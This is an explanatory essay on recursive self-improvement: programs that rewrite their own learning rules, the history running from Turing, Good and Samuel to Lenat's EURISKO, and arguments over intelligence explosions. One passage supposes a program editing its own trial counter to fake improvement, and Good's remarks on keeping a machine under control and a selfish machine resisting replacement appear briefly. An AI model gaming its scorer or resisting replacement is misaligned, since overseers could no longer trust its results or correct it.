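# Recursive self-improvement through programs that rewrite their own learning rules

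## What it means for a program to rewrite its own learning rules

Recursive self-improvement is a sequence of improvements to a system in which each one makes the system better at finding later ones. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to a program that can change its own rules or code. Such a program has rules for solving the current problem and rules for learning from experience. If it can revise its rules for learning, a good revision may help it find the next one. Researchers have tried this in symbolic programs, in neural networks (networks of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths, called weights, store what the network has learned) and, more recently, in programs that use a language model to write code.

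The literature has no settled vocabulary for self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complained that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" blur very different goals. A model that corrects a mistake in its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase are both called "self-improving", though only the agent has changed how it will work on later tasks.

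### Rules, rewrites and scorers

A task rule applies to the problem itself, such as choosing a move in chess or designing a ship. A learning rule specifies how task rules should change based on experience, for instance by giving less weight to any feature of a position that recurs in lost games. A meta-rule creates or changes other rules, including learning rules. Rules at any of these levels may be heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to.

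A rewrite is a change that a program makes to its own rules or code, whether or not the change is an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in which the lowest level, self-modification, covers programs that alter their own code without necessarily getting better at anything. His example is the polymorphic virus, malicious software that alters its own code.

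Calling a rewrite an improvement requires a scorer, which is whatever decides whether the program keeps the rewrite. The scorer may be a reward, a benchmark, a proof or a person. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as getting better according to some evaluator, and they trace the failures of self-improving systems to this dependence on an evaluator.

The fixed part is whatever the system cannot change about itself. It often includes the scorer and nearly always includes the machinery that runs the rules.

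### Learning, learning to learn, and recursion

A program learns, on the usual definition, if its performance improves with experience. Vilalta and Drissi, in a survey of meta-learning, start from that definition. The program's task rules change and its learning rule stays as the programmer wrote it. *Gödel Agent* (2024), which describes a language-model program that edits its own code, has a compact formula for this arrangement:

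πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ), where rₜ = U(E, πₜ)

Here π is the policy, meaning everything that determines how the program acts on the task. E is the environment, U measures how well the policy does there, and r is the resulting feedback. The learning algorithm I takes the old policy and its feedback and returns a new policy. The policy has a time index because it changes from round to round, whereas I stays the same.

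If a program changes how it learns, I needs an index as well. For Vilalta and Drissi, the aim of meta-learning is for a learning mechanism that does badly on a task to adapt before the task comes up again. A meta-rule, M, makes this change by taking the current learning rule and a record of its results and returning a new learning rule. The task rules now benefit both from experience and from a better way of using it. But M stays the same, so the program gets no better at finding learning rules.

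In the recursive case the improved way of learning produces the next improvement. The separate M disappears, and the learning rule takes itself as one of its inputs:

(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ)

The version of I reached by round t produces round t+1. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a useful test for telling this apart from the other arrangements, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. They apply it to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that repeatedly generate programs, evaluate them and keep the good ones. The programs get better, but repeating the loop leaves the rules for proposing, evaluating and selecting them largely unchanged, so Niu and colleagues class both systems as precursors to recursive self-improvement.

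*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes improvements that vanish when an episode ends, improvements that the system carries into later interactions, and changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Only changes to those procedures can make self-improvement recursive, and only if the system retains them.

### A program that walks to 100

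A numerical example illustrates the differences. Suppose a program starts at 0 on a number line and must reach 100 without knowing the target's location. Its only feedback is a signal when a move overshoots, after which it returns to its previous position. The run ends when it lands exactly on the target. Each attempted move counts as one trial, and fewer trials are better.

The task rule is "move forward by the current step", and the step starts at 1. With no learning rule, the step stays at 1 and the program needs 100 trials.

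With a learning rule added, the program doubles its step after a successful move and halves it after an overshoot. It lands on 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 in its first six trials. A step of 64 then overshoots, and a step of 32 takes it to 95. Steps of 64, 32, 16 and 8 all overshoot before a step of 4 reaches 99. After three more overshoots, a step of 1 reaches 100 on the 17th trial.

A meta-rule can change the learning rule. If it raises the factor from 2 to 3, the step triples after a success and shrinks to a third after an overshoot. The program then lands on 1, 4, 13, 40, 67, 94, 97 and 100, overshoots six times, and needs 14 trials. The learning rule has improved, as measured by the number of trials.

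If the target is 63 instead, doubling becomes faster than tripling. It reaches 63 in six trials without overshooting, because 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 add up to exactly 63. Tripling overshoots eight times and takes 17 trials.

| How the step changes | Trials to reach 100 | Trials to reach 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 100 | 63 |
| Factor of 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Factor of 3 | 14 | 17 |

A learning rule that is better on one task can therefore be worse on another. A scorer would keep the rewrite if it tried only the target of 100, but would reject it if it tried only 63. The counts illustrate this but are not evidence about real programs, because they follow entirely from the choice of line, targets and factors.

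So far the program changes how it learns, but its self-improvement is not yet recursive. Suppose the meta-rule is to add 1 to the factor, run again on the target of 100, and keep the new factor if the number of trials falls. The program moves from 2 to 3, then tries 4, which needs 19 trials, and goes back to 3. Finding a better factor did not help the program look for another, because the meta-rule would have added 1 anyway.

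The program is recursive if it searches for its factor in the same way as it searches for its target. It then increases the size of its change to the factor after a success and reduces it after a failure, and the current factor determines by how much. The program starts with a factor of 2, adds 1, and finds that 3 works better. It now triples the change after a success, so it next adds 3 and tries a factor of 6. If it were still doubling, it would have added 2 and tried 5. The rewrite it kept changed which rewrite it tried next, so the program passes the test of Niu and colleagues. However, this brings no improvement, because a factor of 6 needs 19 trials and the program has to reject it.

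*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes structural from effective recursion, using terms from work by Duan and colleagues. Recursion is structural if an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective if the revision also yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Structural recursion can be established by reading the code, but establishing effective recursion takes an experiment. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in robotics, proposes testing the old and new improvement methods with the same starting system, experience and budget. Without those controls, a later version may look like a better improver merely because it had more attempts or an easier starting point.

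Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction between his two upper levels. Weak recursive self-improvement, as he calls it, optimises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the strong form improves the capacity to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) holds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

### Who improves the improver?

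A meta-rule can improve a learning rule, and a meta-meta-rule can improve the meta-rule, but however many levels are added, the top one still has nothing above it to improve it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, point out that in practice, researchers who use meta-learning don't have to design the learning algorithm but usually still have to design the meta-learning algorithm. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that adding another layer to a language-model system likewise moves the problem up a level without solving it.

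One answer is to stop at a top level that the designer writes by hand and that never changes. *Dalek* (2026) mentions a recent system of this kind, Metaⁿ, which fixes one meta-operation and applies the recursion only to its inputs. A fixed top level is simple to test, and the people running the system know what sort of change it can propose. But the system can improve only in ways the top level can express. The meta-rule on the number line, for example, adjusts a single factor, so however long it runs, it will never try one factor for growing the step and another for shrinking it.

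The other answer is self-reference, in which one body of rules applies to itself. Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), argued that a system that can learn how to learn should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. To go beyond the first meta-level, he proposed feeding some initial strategies back onto themselves so that better ones could evolve. He thought the system would need a representation of itself that lets it inspect and manipulate all its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure so that the changes it makes fit its environment.

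Self-reference avoids the regress by removing the separate levels. Any rule can take any rule as its input, including itself, so a finite set of rules can replace an endless series of levels. The program produces a later version of its rules where it would otherwise need a higher level. For example, Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), did not separate rules from meta-rules, and Zhang and colleagues put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one editable program.

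A program that can rewrite its own learning rules will not necessarily rewrite them well. In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, Schmidhuber (1993) designed a network that can read and alter all its own weights, including those that do the reading and altering, but he noted that such a system must still learn to use this mechanism. Self-reference removes a limit that the designer would otherwise have imposed, but it does not make good rewrites easier to find.

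### Why something usually stays fixed

Even self-referential systems keep a fixed part, and the reasons differ for the interpreter and the scorer.

The interpreter is whatever runs the rules, which are otherwise only text or numbers. A program may rewrite its own interpreter, but then some further layer, such as the operating system or the processor, has to run the new one. In Schmidhuber's network, every weight can change, but the equations for reading and changing weights are hard-wired. Changing the machinery that makes changes is also risky, because a mistake there can leave the system unable to repair itself, while a bad task rule only leads to a few poor moves. Lenat had hoped that his program would modify its own control code, but he reports that the attempts always ended in bugs. In principle, a fixed interpreter does little to limit what a system can become. Zhang and colleagues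 point out that their system edits code in Python, a general-purpose programming language, and so could in theory build any program that a computer can run.

It is harder to let the program rewrite its scorer. Schmidhuber writes, "There is no way of making everything adaptive". A system must always favour algorithms that lead to desirable evaluations, and he does not allow it to change this basic rule. If the program in the number line example could edit its own trial counter, its easiest rewrite would be to stop the counter, and this would score as a great improvement.

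Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested how small the fixed part can be. In their method, a network makes all the changes to its own variables without a hand-designed procedure, and the experimenters' only contribution to the search is a rule that gives better-performing versions more running time. They leave open whether that rule is itself a minimal meta-learning algorithm. It seems to be at least a scorer, since it is the only part of the method that favors one version over another.

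Keeping parts of the system fixed also helps experimenters interpret their results. If the test changes along with the program, they can't tell whether a higher score means a better program or an easier test. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, kept the evaluation fixed, and in their main experiments they also kept the rule for choosing which earlier version to modify, to isolate the effect of self-modification.

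A fixed scorer can measure the wrong thing, as the targets of 100 and 63 show. Chen and colleagues concede that their classification takes the objective as given and does not track whether it is still the right one. They divide the field mainly by type of scorer. They use "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and reserve "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded form.

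## The argument for self-improving rule-writers and its origins

Computer scientists described programs that modify themselves before anyone had a computer with enough memory to try one. The idea that such a program might get better at modifying itself came later. Some of the best-known statements of this idea are about a machine that designs another machine. The first successful learning programs could not revise how they learned.

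### Turing on instructions that change

Turing (1947), in *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, told the London Mathematical Society about a computer then under development at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, whose programs were sets of "instruction tables". Until then, he said, people had given computing machines only jobs they had thought out in detail. He asked his audience to suppose that a machine's initial tables "might on occasion, if good reason arose, modify those tables". After a while the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be producing the results its users first wanted, much more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

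The gain he mentioned was in efficiency at the original job. He did not suggest that the altered tables would be better at altering tables. He wanted a machine that learns from experience, and said that letting it alter its instructions provides a mechanism for this but on its own "does not get us very far". He also warned against expecting a machine to build up many tables by itself. Human mathematicians need long training and still add little to knowledge, and he thought a machine would likewise need contact with people.

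In the same lecture, Turing divided the people around the computer into "servants", who feed it with cards, and "masters", who plan its instruction tables. He expected the masters to lose work too, because once a technique for planning tables becomes stereotyped, someone can devise tables that let the computer carry it out.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine may help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It could observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He expected this in the near future.

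He also dealt with an apparent paradox. A machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so they cannot change. But a learning machine is supposed to be one whose rules do change. Turing answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He presumably meant that laws come and go under a Constitution that stays in place. The fixed part of a learning machine is then its basic way of operating, and the stored rules can change without contradiction. Nothing in this answer exempts learning rules from change, provided that they are among the stored rules. (The Constitution also contains a procedure for amending itself, which makes the parallel better suited to self-reference than Turing needed.)

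The paper comes closest to self-written learning rules in its discussion of a machine with a built-in system of logic. Logic permits many steps at any point, so the machine also needs rules about which step to take, such as a rule against using a method that has proved slower than another. Turing wrote that people would supply some of these rules and that the machine might produce others from experience. A machine that wrote a good rule would reason better afterwards. He did not go on to consider whether it would also become better at writing such rules.

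Turing relied on a person to improve the learner itself. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his own pace would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. He therefore proposed writing a simpler "child" program and educating it. An experimenter would teach one child program, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the changes between child programs to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

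### Learning under a rule the programmer fixed

Turing had already worked through a learning rule on paper. His report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) describes a machine controlled by a table that says what to do in each situation, with many entries left blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it chooses at random between two alternatives and makes a tentative entry. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. In one short trial the machine fell into repeating the same two actions, and a single pain signal broke the cycle.

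The entries in the table are task rules, and the procedure with pencil and ink is the learning rule, which no entry can change. After adding an external memory, Turing trained such a machine until it could run any program, but he found his technique "perhaps a little disappointing". He had to reconstruct the machine's hidden table from thousands of its actions and then decide which entries he wanted, which is not how anyone teaches a child. He had also hoped to see the machine reuse old routines in new ones, such as using addition to multiply once it had learnt to add, but he could not experiment on a large enough scale by hand.

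*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as control of the centre. The program compared this score with the one it obtained by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. It used 16 features at a time and replaced the least useful ones with others from a reserve list. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of machine time.

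But Samuel wrote all 38 features and the procedures for adjusting weights and replacing features, and play changed none of them. He wanted the program to generate its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

Donald Waterman's poker program, described in *Generalization Learning Techniques for Automating the Learning of Heuristics* (1970), was closer to a rule-writer. It stored its betting heuristics as separate if-then rules. After a poor bet, it could add a rule or alter the conditions of an existing one so that it would bet differently in similar situations. Either a human trainer supplied the better bet or the program deduced it. The program could not revise its procedure for turning these corrections into rules.

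Both programs therefore improved their task rules using a learning rule that stayed as the programmer wrote it. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had meanwhile proposed a way for a program to work on some of its own parts. Their General Problem Solver compared its present situation with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for operations that tend to reduce it. In algebra, for instance, the difference might be an unwanted term on one side of an equation, and the operation might be subtracting that term from both sides. A person had to supply the differences and the table for each new kind of problem.

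*A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1960) proposed making the search for a good set of differences another problem for the same program. The program would start with a poor set and apply operations to change it until it met certain standards. It would then be using its problem-solving method to produce the differences that the method needs.

The program would still not necessarily improve itself recursively. Better differences for algebra help it solve algebra problems, but revising a set of differences is another kind of problem, which requires its own set of differences. The process is recursive only if the program also works on the differences that guide its revisions. Lenat later planned this kind of recursion for EURISKO, in which heuristics would work on heuristics.

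### Machines that design machines

Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", at which point an "explosion" would clearly occur.

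*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the famous version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

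Suppose people have built the best machine they can, and it is ultraintelligent. It is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine that they could not. Since the first machine was the best they could build, the new one should be better. This is a reasonable argument for one successor, if a better machine is possible at all, but it is weaker for the next. The new machine is a better designer than its predecessor, but its own successor may be much harder to design. The definition of ultraintelligence does not settle whether design ability or difficulty increases faster, so Good's "unquestionably" depends on a further assumption.

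Good (1962) had also suggested that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and that people could get round this by permitting it to improve itself, "for example, by becoming larger". He returned to both ideas in the later paper. Becoming larger does not involve a program rewriting its rules, because a machine with more memory and more processors may do better while learning in exactly the same way as before.

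A machine that designs a successor can use principles quite unlike its own and does not have to understand its own workings. If the design is bad, it can try again. But it has to design an entire machine that is better than itself, and somebody has to build it. A program that edits itself starts with something that already works and can make small changes. However, it needs access to the relevant parts of its own code, and a bad edit may damage the part needed to undo it.

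Software makes the distinction between designing a successor and editing oneself less sharp, because a program can edit a copy of itself, compare the copy with the original, and then hand over to the copy. That program has both designed a successor and edited itself. Good similarly wrote in 1962 that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. Working on a copy largely removes the danger to the editing machinery, since the original survives a failed edit, but the program still has to find an edit that helps.

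Marvin Minsky's statement is about programs that edit themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1966 article for *Scientific American*, he predicted a rapid process of evolution as soon as programmers could give a program "a genuine capacity for self-improvement". He expected the machine to improve both itself and its model of itself. The self-model goes beyond Good's argument, since a machine could design successors without one. Minsky's prediction is also conditional on the program having a "genuine" capacity. If that means a capacity that continues to yield improvements, Minsky has assumed most of what the argument needs to establish. If it means only that the program can improve itself once, a rapid process does not follow.

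### The argument in premises

Four premises are enough to get from a program that writes rules to recursive self-improvement:

1. Writing rules is a task that rules can guide.
2. The rules that guide rule-writing are open to rewriting.
3. The program can find a rewrite that makes it better at finding rewrites.
4. Further rewrites of this kind remain available, and within the program's reach, at each later stage.

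There is little reason to doubt that rules can guide the writing of rules. In a 1948 report, Turing argued that writing a program can be treated as a search. Every program can be represented by a whole number, so finding a program that performs some calculation amounts to finding a number with a certain property. Trying the numbers in order would be hopeless, since the right one would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has 302 digits, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Any practical search therefore needs guidance about where to look, which people who write programs evidently have.

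A program's design determines whether it can rewrite its guiding rules. Turing's stored tables could allow this, but Samuel's program cannot change its own procedures for adjusting weights and features.

Giving a program access to its own learning rule is easier than getting it to find a rewrite that makes it better at writing rules. A better rule may exist, but even a program with full access may never reach it using its current rule. Richard Friedberg's experiments in the late 1950s with a machine that changed its instructions partly at random gave early grounds for caution.

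Suppose nevertheless that the program succeeds. Call its original way of finding rewrites I₀ and the improved one I₁. The first three premises imply that I₀ can find I₁ and that I₁ is better than I₀ at finding rewrites, but not that I₁ can find a still better I₂. The easy improvements may be gone, or the program may be unable to express any that remain. In Samuel's program, for example, some choice of 16 features and their weights must be the best available for winning games, and once the program reached it, it could not improve further.

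A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the first number and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Finding I₁ corresponds to the first part, and the premise that further rewrites remain within reach corresponds to the second. Without that premise, the argument supports only one improvement.

The number of possible programs might support this premise. A system that edits code in a general-purpose language will not run out of things to try, unlike Samuel's program with its 38 features. But most possible programs are useless, and having more of them does not make the good ones easier to find. The historical record is also some evidence against the premise. Some AI researchers call the idea of an unboundedly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy", because learning systems that were meant to improve themselves repeatedly stopped improving at a low level.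 These results come from the systems people built, and do not show that every possible system must stop in the same way.

Turing's 1950 paper compares a mind receiving ideas to a pile of uranium receiving neutrons, an analogy that also fits self-improving programs well. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above that size. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but offered no proof that one could.

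The same arithmetic applies to rewrites. Suppose each useful rewrite leads, on average, to 0.8 further useful rewrites that the program would not otherwise have found. One initial rewrite then leads to an expected total of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

useful rewrites, counting the first. Each one helps to bring about later ones, so an observer who looked at the early rounds could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. If the average were 1.2 instead, the expected number would increase with each generation, for as long as the average held.

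### A sequence need not accelerate

A program may find improvements at a steady or falling rate, even if it never runs out of them. For example, suppose a program runs one trial a minute and needs 100 trials to find its first improvement. Each improvement doubles the number of trials it can run in a minute, but later improvements take more trials to find. The table shows how many minutes it takes to find each of the first four.

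| Trials needed for each new improvement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many as for the last | 100 | 75 | 56 | 42 |
| Twice as many | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three times as many | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |

All four premises hold in every row. The program finds a change that makes it better at finding changes, and it can always find another. Improvements come faster only when the program's speed grows by a larger factor than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. When difficulty triples, the program keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

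The size of each improvement matters as well as the time it takes. If the first adds 10 points to the program's performance on some test, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, even if the improvements arrive faster and faster. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, and an argument for an explosion needs an account of how difficulty and gains change as the program improves. Good and Minsky did not give one in these passages, but Ray Solomonoff later wrote growth equations for this purpose.

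### Does skill at the task carry over to self-revision?

People who find the argument persuasive often assume that a program that gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself. Good did not need to prove this because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. A program that has learned one task is not necessarily good at revising itself.

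Samuel's program is a counterexample. Getting better at checkers did not help it generate new features or find a better way to adjust its weights, because playing checkers involves neither. Even if it had become world champion, it would still have used the learning rule Samuel wrote. Better play did help it learn indirectly, because stronger opponents in self-play and more accurate look-ahead scores can provide better feedback. A learning program can therefore learn more from a better task rule without changing how it learns, but this benefit ends when the program can learn nothing more from the feedback.

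Programming is a more favourable case because an agent built to repair other people's code can apply much of the same skill to its own. However, a repair task usually comes with a description of what is wrong, and often with a test that the corrected code must pass. When the agent revises itself, it has to work out which weakness matters and what sort of change would improve its performance across many future tasks. It may be poor at choosing changes even if it can implement any of them correctly.

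A program's skill at revising itself may also depend on abilities that its task never exercises, such as designing an experiment to compare two learning rules. A scorer that rewards only task performance gives no direct credit for these abilities. They can still improve by chance, or because they help in a later round, but rising scores would not be evidence that these abilities had improved.

### Can the program tell a better rule from a worse one?

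Each of the early schemes had a way to judge changes. In Turing's schemes, a teacher sent pain and pleasure signals to the paper machine, and the experimenter judged the child programs. Samuel's program could compare its estimates with the results of looking ahead. A proposal for a program that rewrites its learning rules must include a comparable way to judge those rules, and judging them usually takes much more work.

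Suppose that 20 games are enough to judge a change to a task rule. To judge a learning rule, the program has to test the task rules it produces. It might test 50 changes with 20 games each, which takes 1,000 games. Judging a rule for inventing learning rules by testing 50 of the learning rules it produces would then take 50,000 games. The numbers are arbitrary, but the multiplication is hard to avoid if the program judges each rule by the rules it produces. The program can use fewer games at each level, but it will make more mistakes. If it judges each rewrite correctly nine times out of ten, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 35%.

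These mistakes can build up, because a faulty learning rule affects later changes. A program can limit the damage by keeping old versions, but it must still detect when to restore one.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this judgment has to come from trying candidates out on tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes their coding agent, which revises itself without seeing how its new versions perform. In each round, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes several changes, each meant to fix a specific limitation. The system makes each change in a separate copy of the agent, and automatic checks discard copies that do not run properly. The language model then reads the remaining copies, looks for changes that complement or conflict with one another, and combines a compatible selection into one new version. If this version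 fails stricter operating checks, the system keeps the old one.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that use task results to guide their search, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as Ren and colleagues' method. So a program can produce a much better version of itself without scoring every candidate on the task.

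The program may still need a source of judgment. The language model read the changes to decide which were worth combining, an ability it presumably gained from its earlier training on human code. The rounds of self-revision did not retrain the model. Performance also collapsed when the experimenters removed the automatic checks, even though these test only whether a version runs, not how well it solves problems. A programmer could write such checks for code in advance, but they would miss a change to a learning rule that runs without error and learns slightly worse. To detect that, the program would need either a longer trial or a judge that can recognize the difference from the code.

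## EURISKO, a program whose rules wrote rules

EURISKO was a program that used heuristics to make discoveries, including discoveries about its own heuristics. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 and described it at length in 1983, while at Stanford University. It worked on problems ranging from number theory to computer chip design, and its designs for a war game won a national tournament two years running. EURISKO evaluated its heuristics largely by keeping records of how they performed. During the war-game work, Lenat also reviewed the results every morning and removed the heuristics he thought were bad.

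### How AM ran out of heuristics

Lenat built EURISKO to overcome the limits of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which he had written for his doctoral thesis. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) traces AM to Lenat's disappointment with an earlier program. It could reproduce another researcher's well-known thesis program but do nothing else, because Lenat had given it only the facts needed for that job. He concluded that having a known goal made a program's task too easy, so he designed AM to explore mathematics without one.

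*The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes how AM worked. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and 243 heuristics. Each concept had about 20 entries to fill in, such as examples and generalisations, which gave AM some 2,000 small tasks. AM kept these on an agenda and worked on the task with the best reasons for doing it.

One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. It tried random pairs and found that hardly any were equal. One heuristic then proposed a looser test, and another made one by deleting part of the definition of equality. The new test was true whenever two sets had the same number of elements, and it led AM to the idea of number. AM went on to arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

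In its longest run, which took one hour of processor time, AM defined 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. Then it began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Lenat blamed AM's decline on its heuristics. To find heuristics for a concept, AM searched more general concepts. For pairs of primes that differ by two, it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets before it found any, so it was doing number theory with heuristics about sets. When Lenat added a few dozen geometry concepts, the same decline soon set in, and adding geometry heuristics only delayed it.

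AM's heuristics served as its learning rules because they determined how its stock of concepts grew, but AM could not change them. To fix this, Lenat treated heuristics as another field to explore. He expected AM's methods to work on heuristics much as they had on mathematics, but good results took him about six years, partly because Lisp, the language of both AM and EURISKO, expresses mathematical ideas far more compactly than heuristics.

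### Units, slots and worth

EURISKO stored its knowledge in units, records with named slots for different kinds of information. Lenat reproduces the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game Traveller. Its IsA slot lists the gun's categories, and its Worth slot gives the gun's value to a ship on a scale from 0 to 1,000. This value started at 500 and fell to 100 because ships in simulated battles could carry enough armour to make the gun useless.

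A second slot, MyWorth, records how useful the unit has been to EURISKO itself, including how often changes to it have been worthwhile. The energy gun's MyWorth fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little. EURISKO thus scored how good a weapon was separately from how rewarding it was to study.

In EURISKO, heuristics were units too. A heuristic in AM had one condition and one action, each often a large block of code. Lenat split these blocks into many smaller slots. IfPotentiallyRelevant, for example, holds a quick test of whether a rule might apply to the current task, and IfTrulyRelevant holds a slower, more thorough one. Different Then slots hold different kinds of action, such as defining a new concept or printing a message. A rewrite could therefore change one small part of a rule without changing the rest.

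Each kind of slot also had its own unit, so EURISKO could add to the vocabulary in which it wrote its rules. When it designed circuits, for instance, the Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. One heuristic proposed dividing overloaded slots, and another suggested how. EURISKO replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions (areas of a chip with added impurities) and so on. It could then write rules that applied only to gates.

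### Selecting, executing and reviewing

EURISKO ran three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. The middle loop chose a task within that topic, and the inner loop chose a heuristic to apply to the task. Each loop made its choice, acted on it and reviewed the result.

EURISKO had a separate agenda for each topic. It usually stayed with a topic for minutes of processor time but occasionally for days, because Lenat thought that research fields go through dull stretches between bursts of discovery. A program that left at the first dull stretch would make only shallow discoveries in many fields.

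The rating of a task depended on the reasons for doing it. Reasons often became outdated while a task waited, but new ones rarely appeared, so EURISKO recalculated the rating of the top task before starting it. If the rating had dropped below that of the second task, the program put the first one back in the queue and did the same check on the second. It didn't need to recalculate the rest, since their ratings were unlikely to have risen.

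EURISKO then collected the heuristics that might be relevant, tested their conditions and ran those whose conditions were met. Afterwards, it recorded how long the task took and how many rules succeeded. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might enable it to succeed next time.

Because Lenat did not separate meta-rules from other rules, a heuristic that advised generalising any operation that is often useful could apply to multiplication or to another heuristic. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives an example of a rule that writes rules. The rule looks for two slots in a unit that can hold the same type of value, and writes a heuristic that recommends studying cases where the two values are equal. When EURISKO applied it to the two inputs of a function, it produced a heuristic for studying what a function does when both inputs are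 the same. With equal inputs, addition becomes doubling and multiplication becomes squaring. When EURISKO applied the rule to one input and the output, it produced a heuristic for studying inputs that a function leaves unchanged.

Lenat had already written the doubling and squaring heuristic by hand for AM, so the example shows that the rule could produce a good heuristic, but not that it could find one people had missed.

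EURISKO later separated out the meta-rules by itself, mainly for what Lenat calls aesthetic reasons. It kept the distinction because it detected that meta-rules usually take much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat thought this made sense, since testing a rule may mean creating and testing a dozen concepts first.

### What happened to H12

Lenat follows one rewrite from beginning to end. It started with a heuristic called H12, whose purpose he does not give. EURISKO had used H12 many times, and another of its heuristics was to generalise any operation with a long record of success. So EURISKO added the task of generalising H12 to its agenda, and eventually worked on it.

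Several heuristics offered ways of doing this. One of them replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot with OR and saved the result as a new rule. The change seems sensible at first, because a rule that needs only one of its conditions to hold will apply more often than one that needs all of them.

The new rule passed its first test much more often than H12, but it did not pass the second, more thorough test any more often, and its first test did not run noticeably faster. As a made-up example, suppose H12 had two independent conditions, each true of half of all tasks. Joining them with AND would let through a quarter of all tasks, while joining them with OR would let through three quarters. If the thorough test then rejected all the extra tasks, the program would have done more work for no benefit.

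EURISKO deleted the new rule. It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier. Lenat lists three:

- never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalise the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

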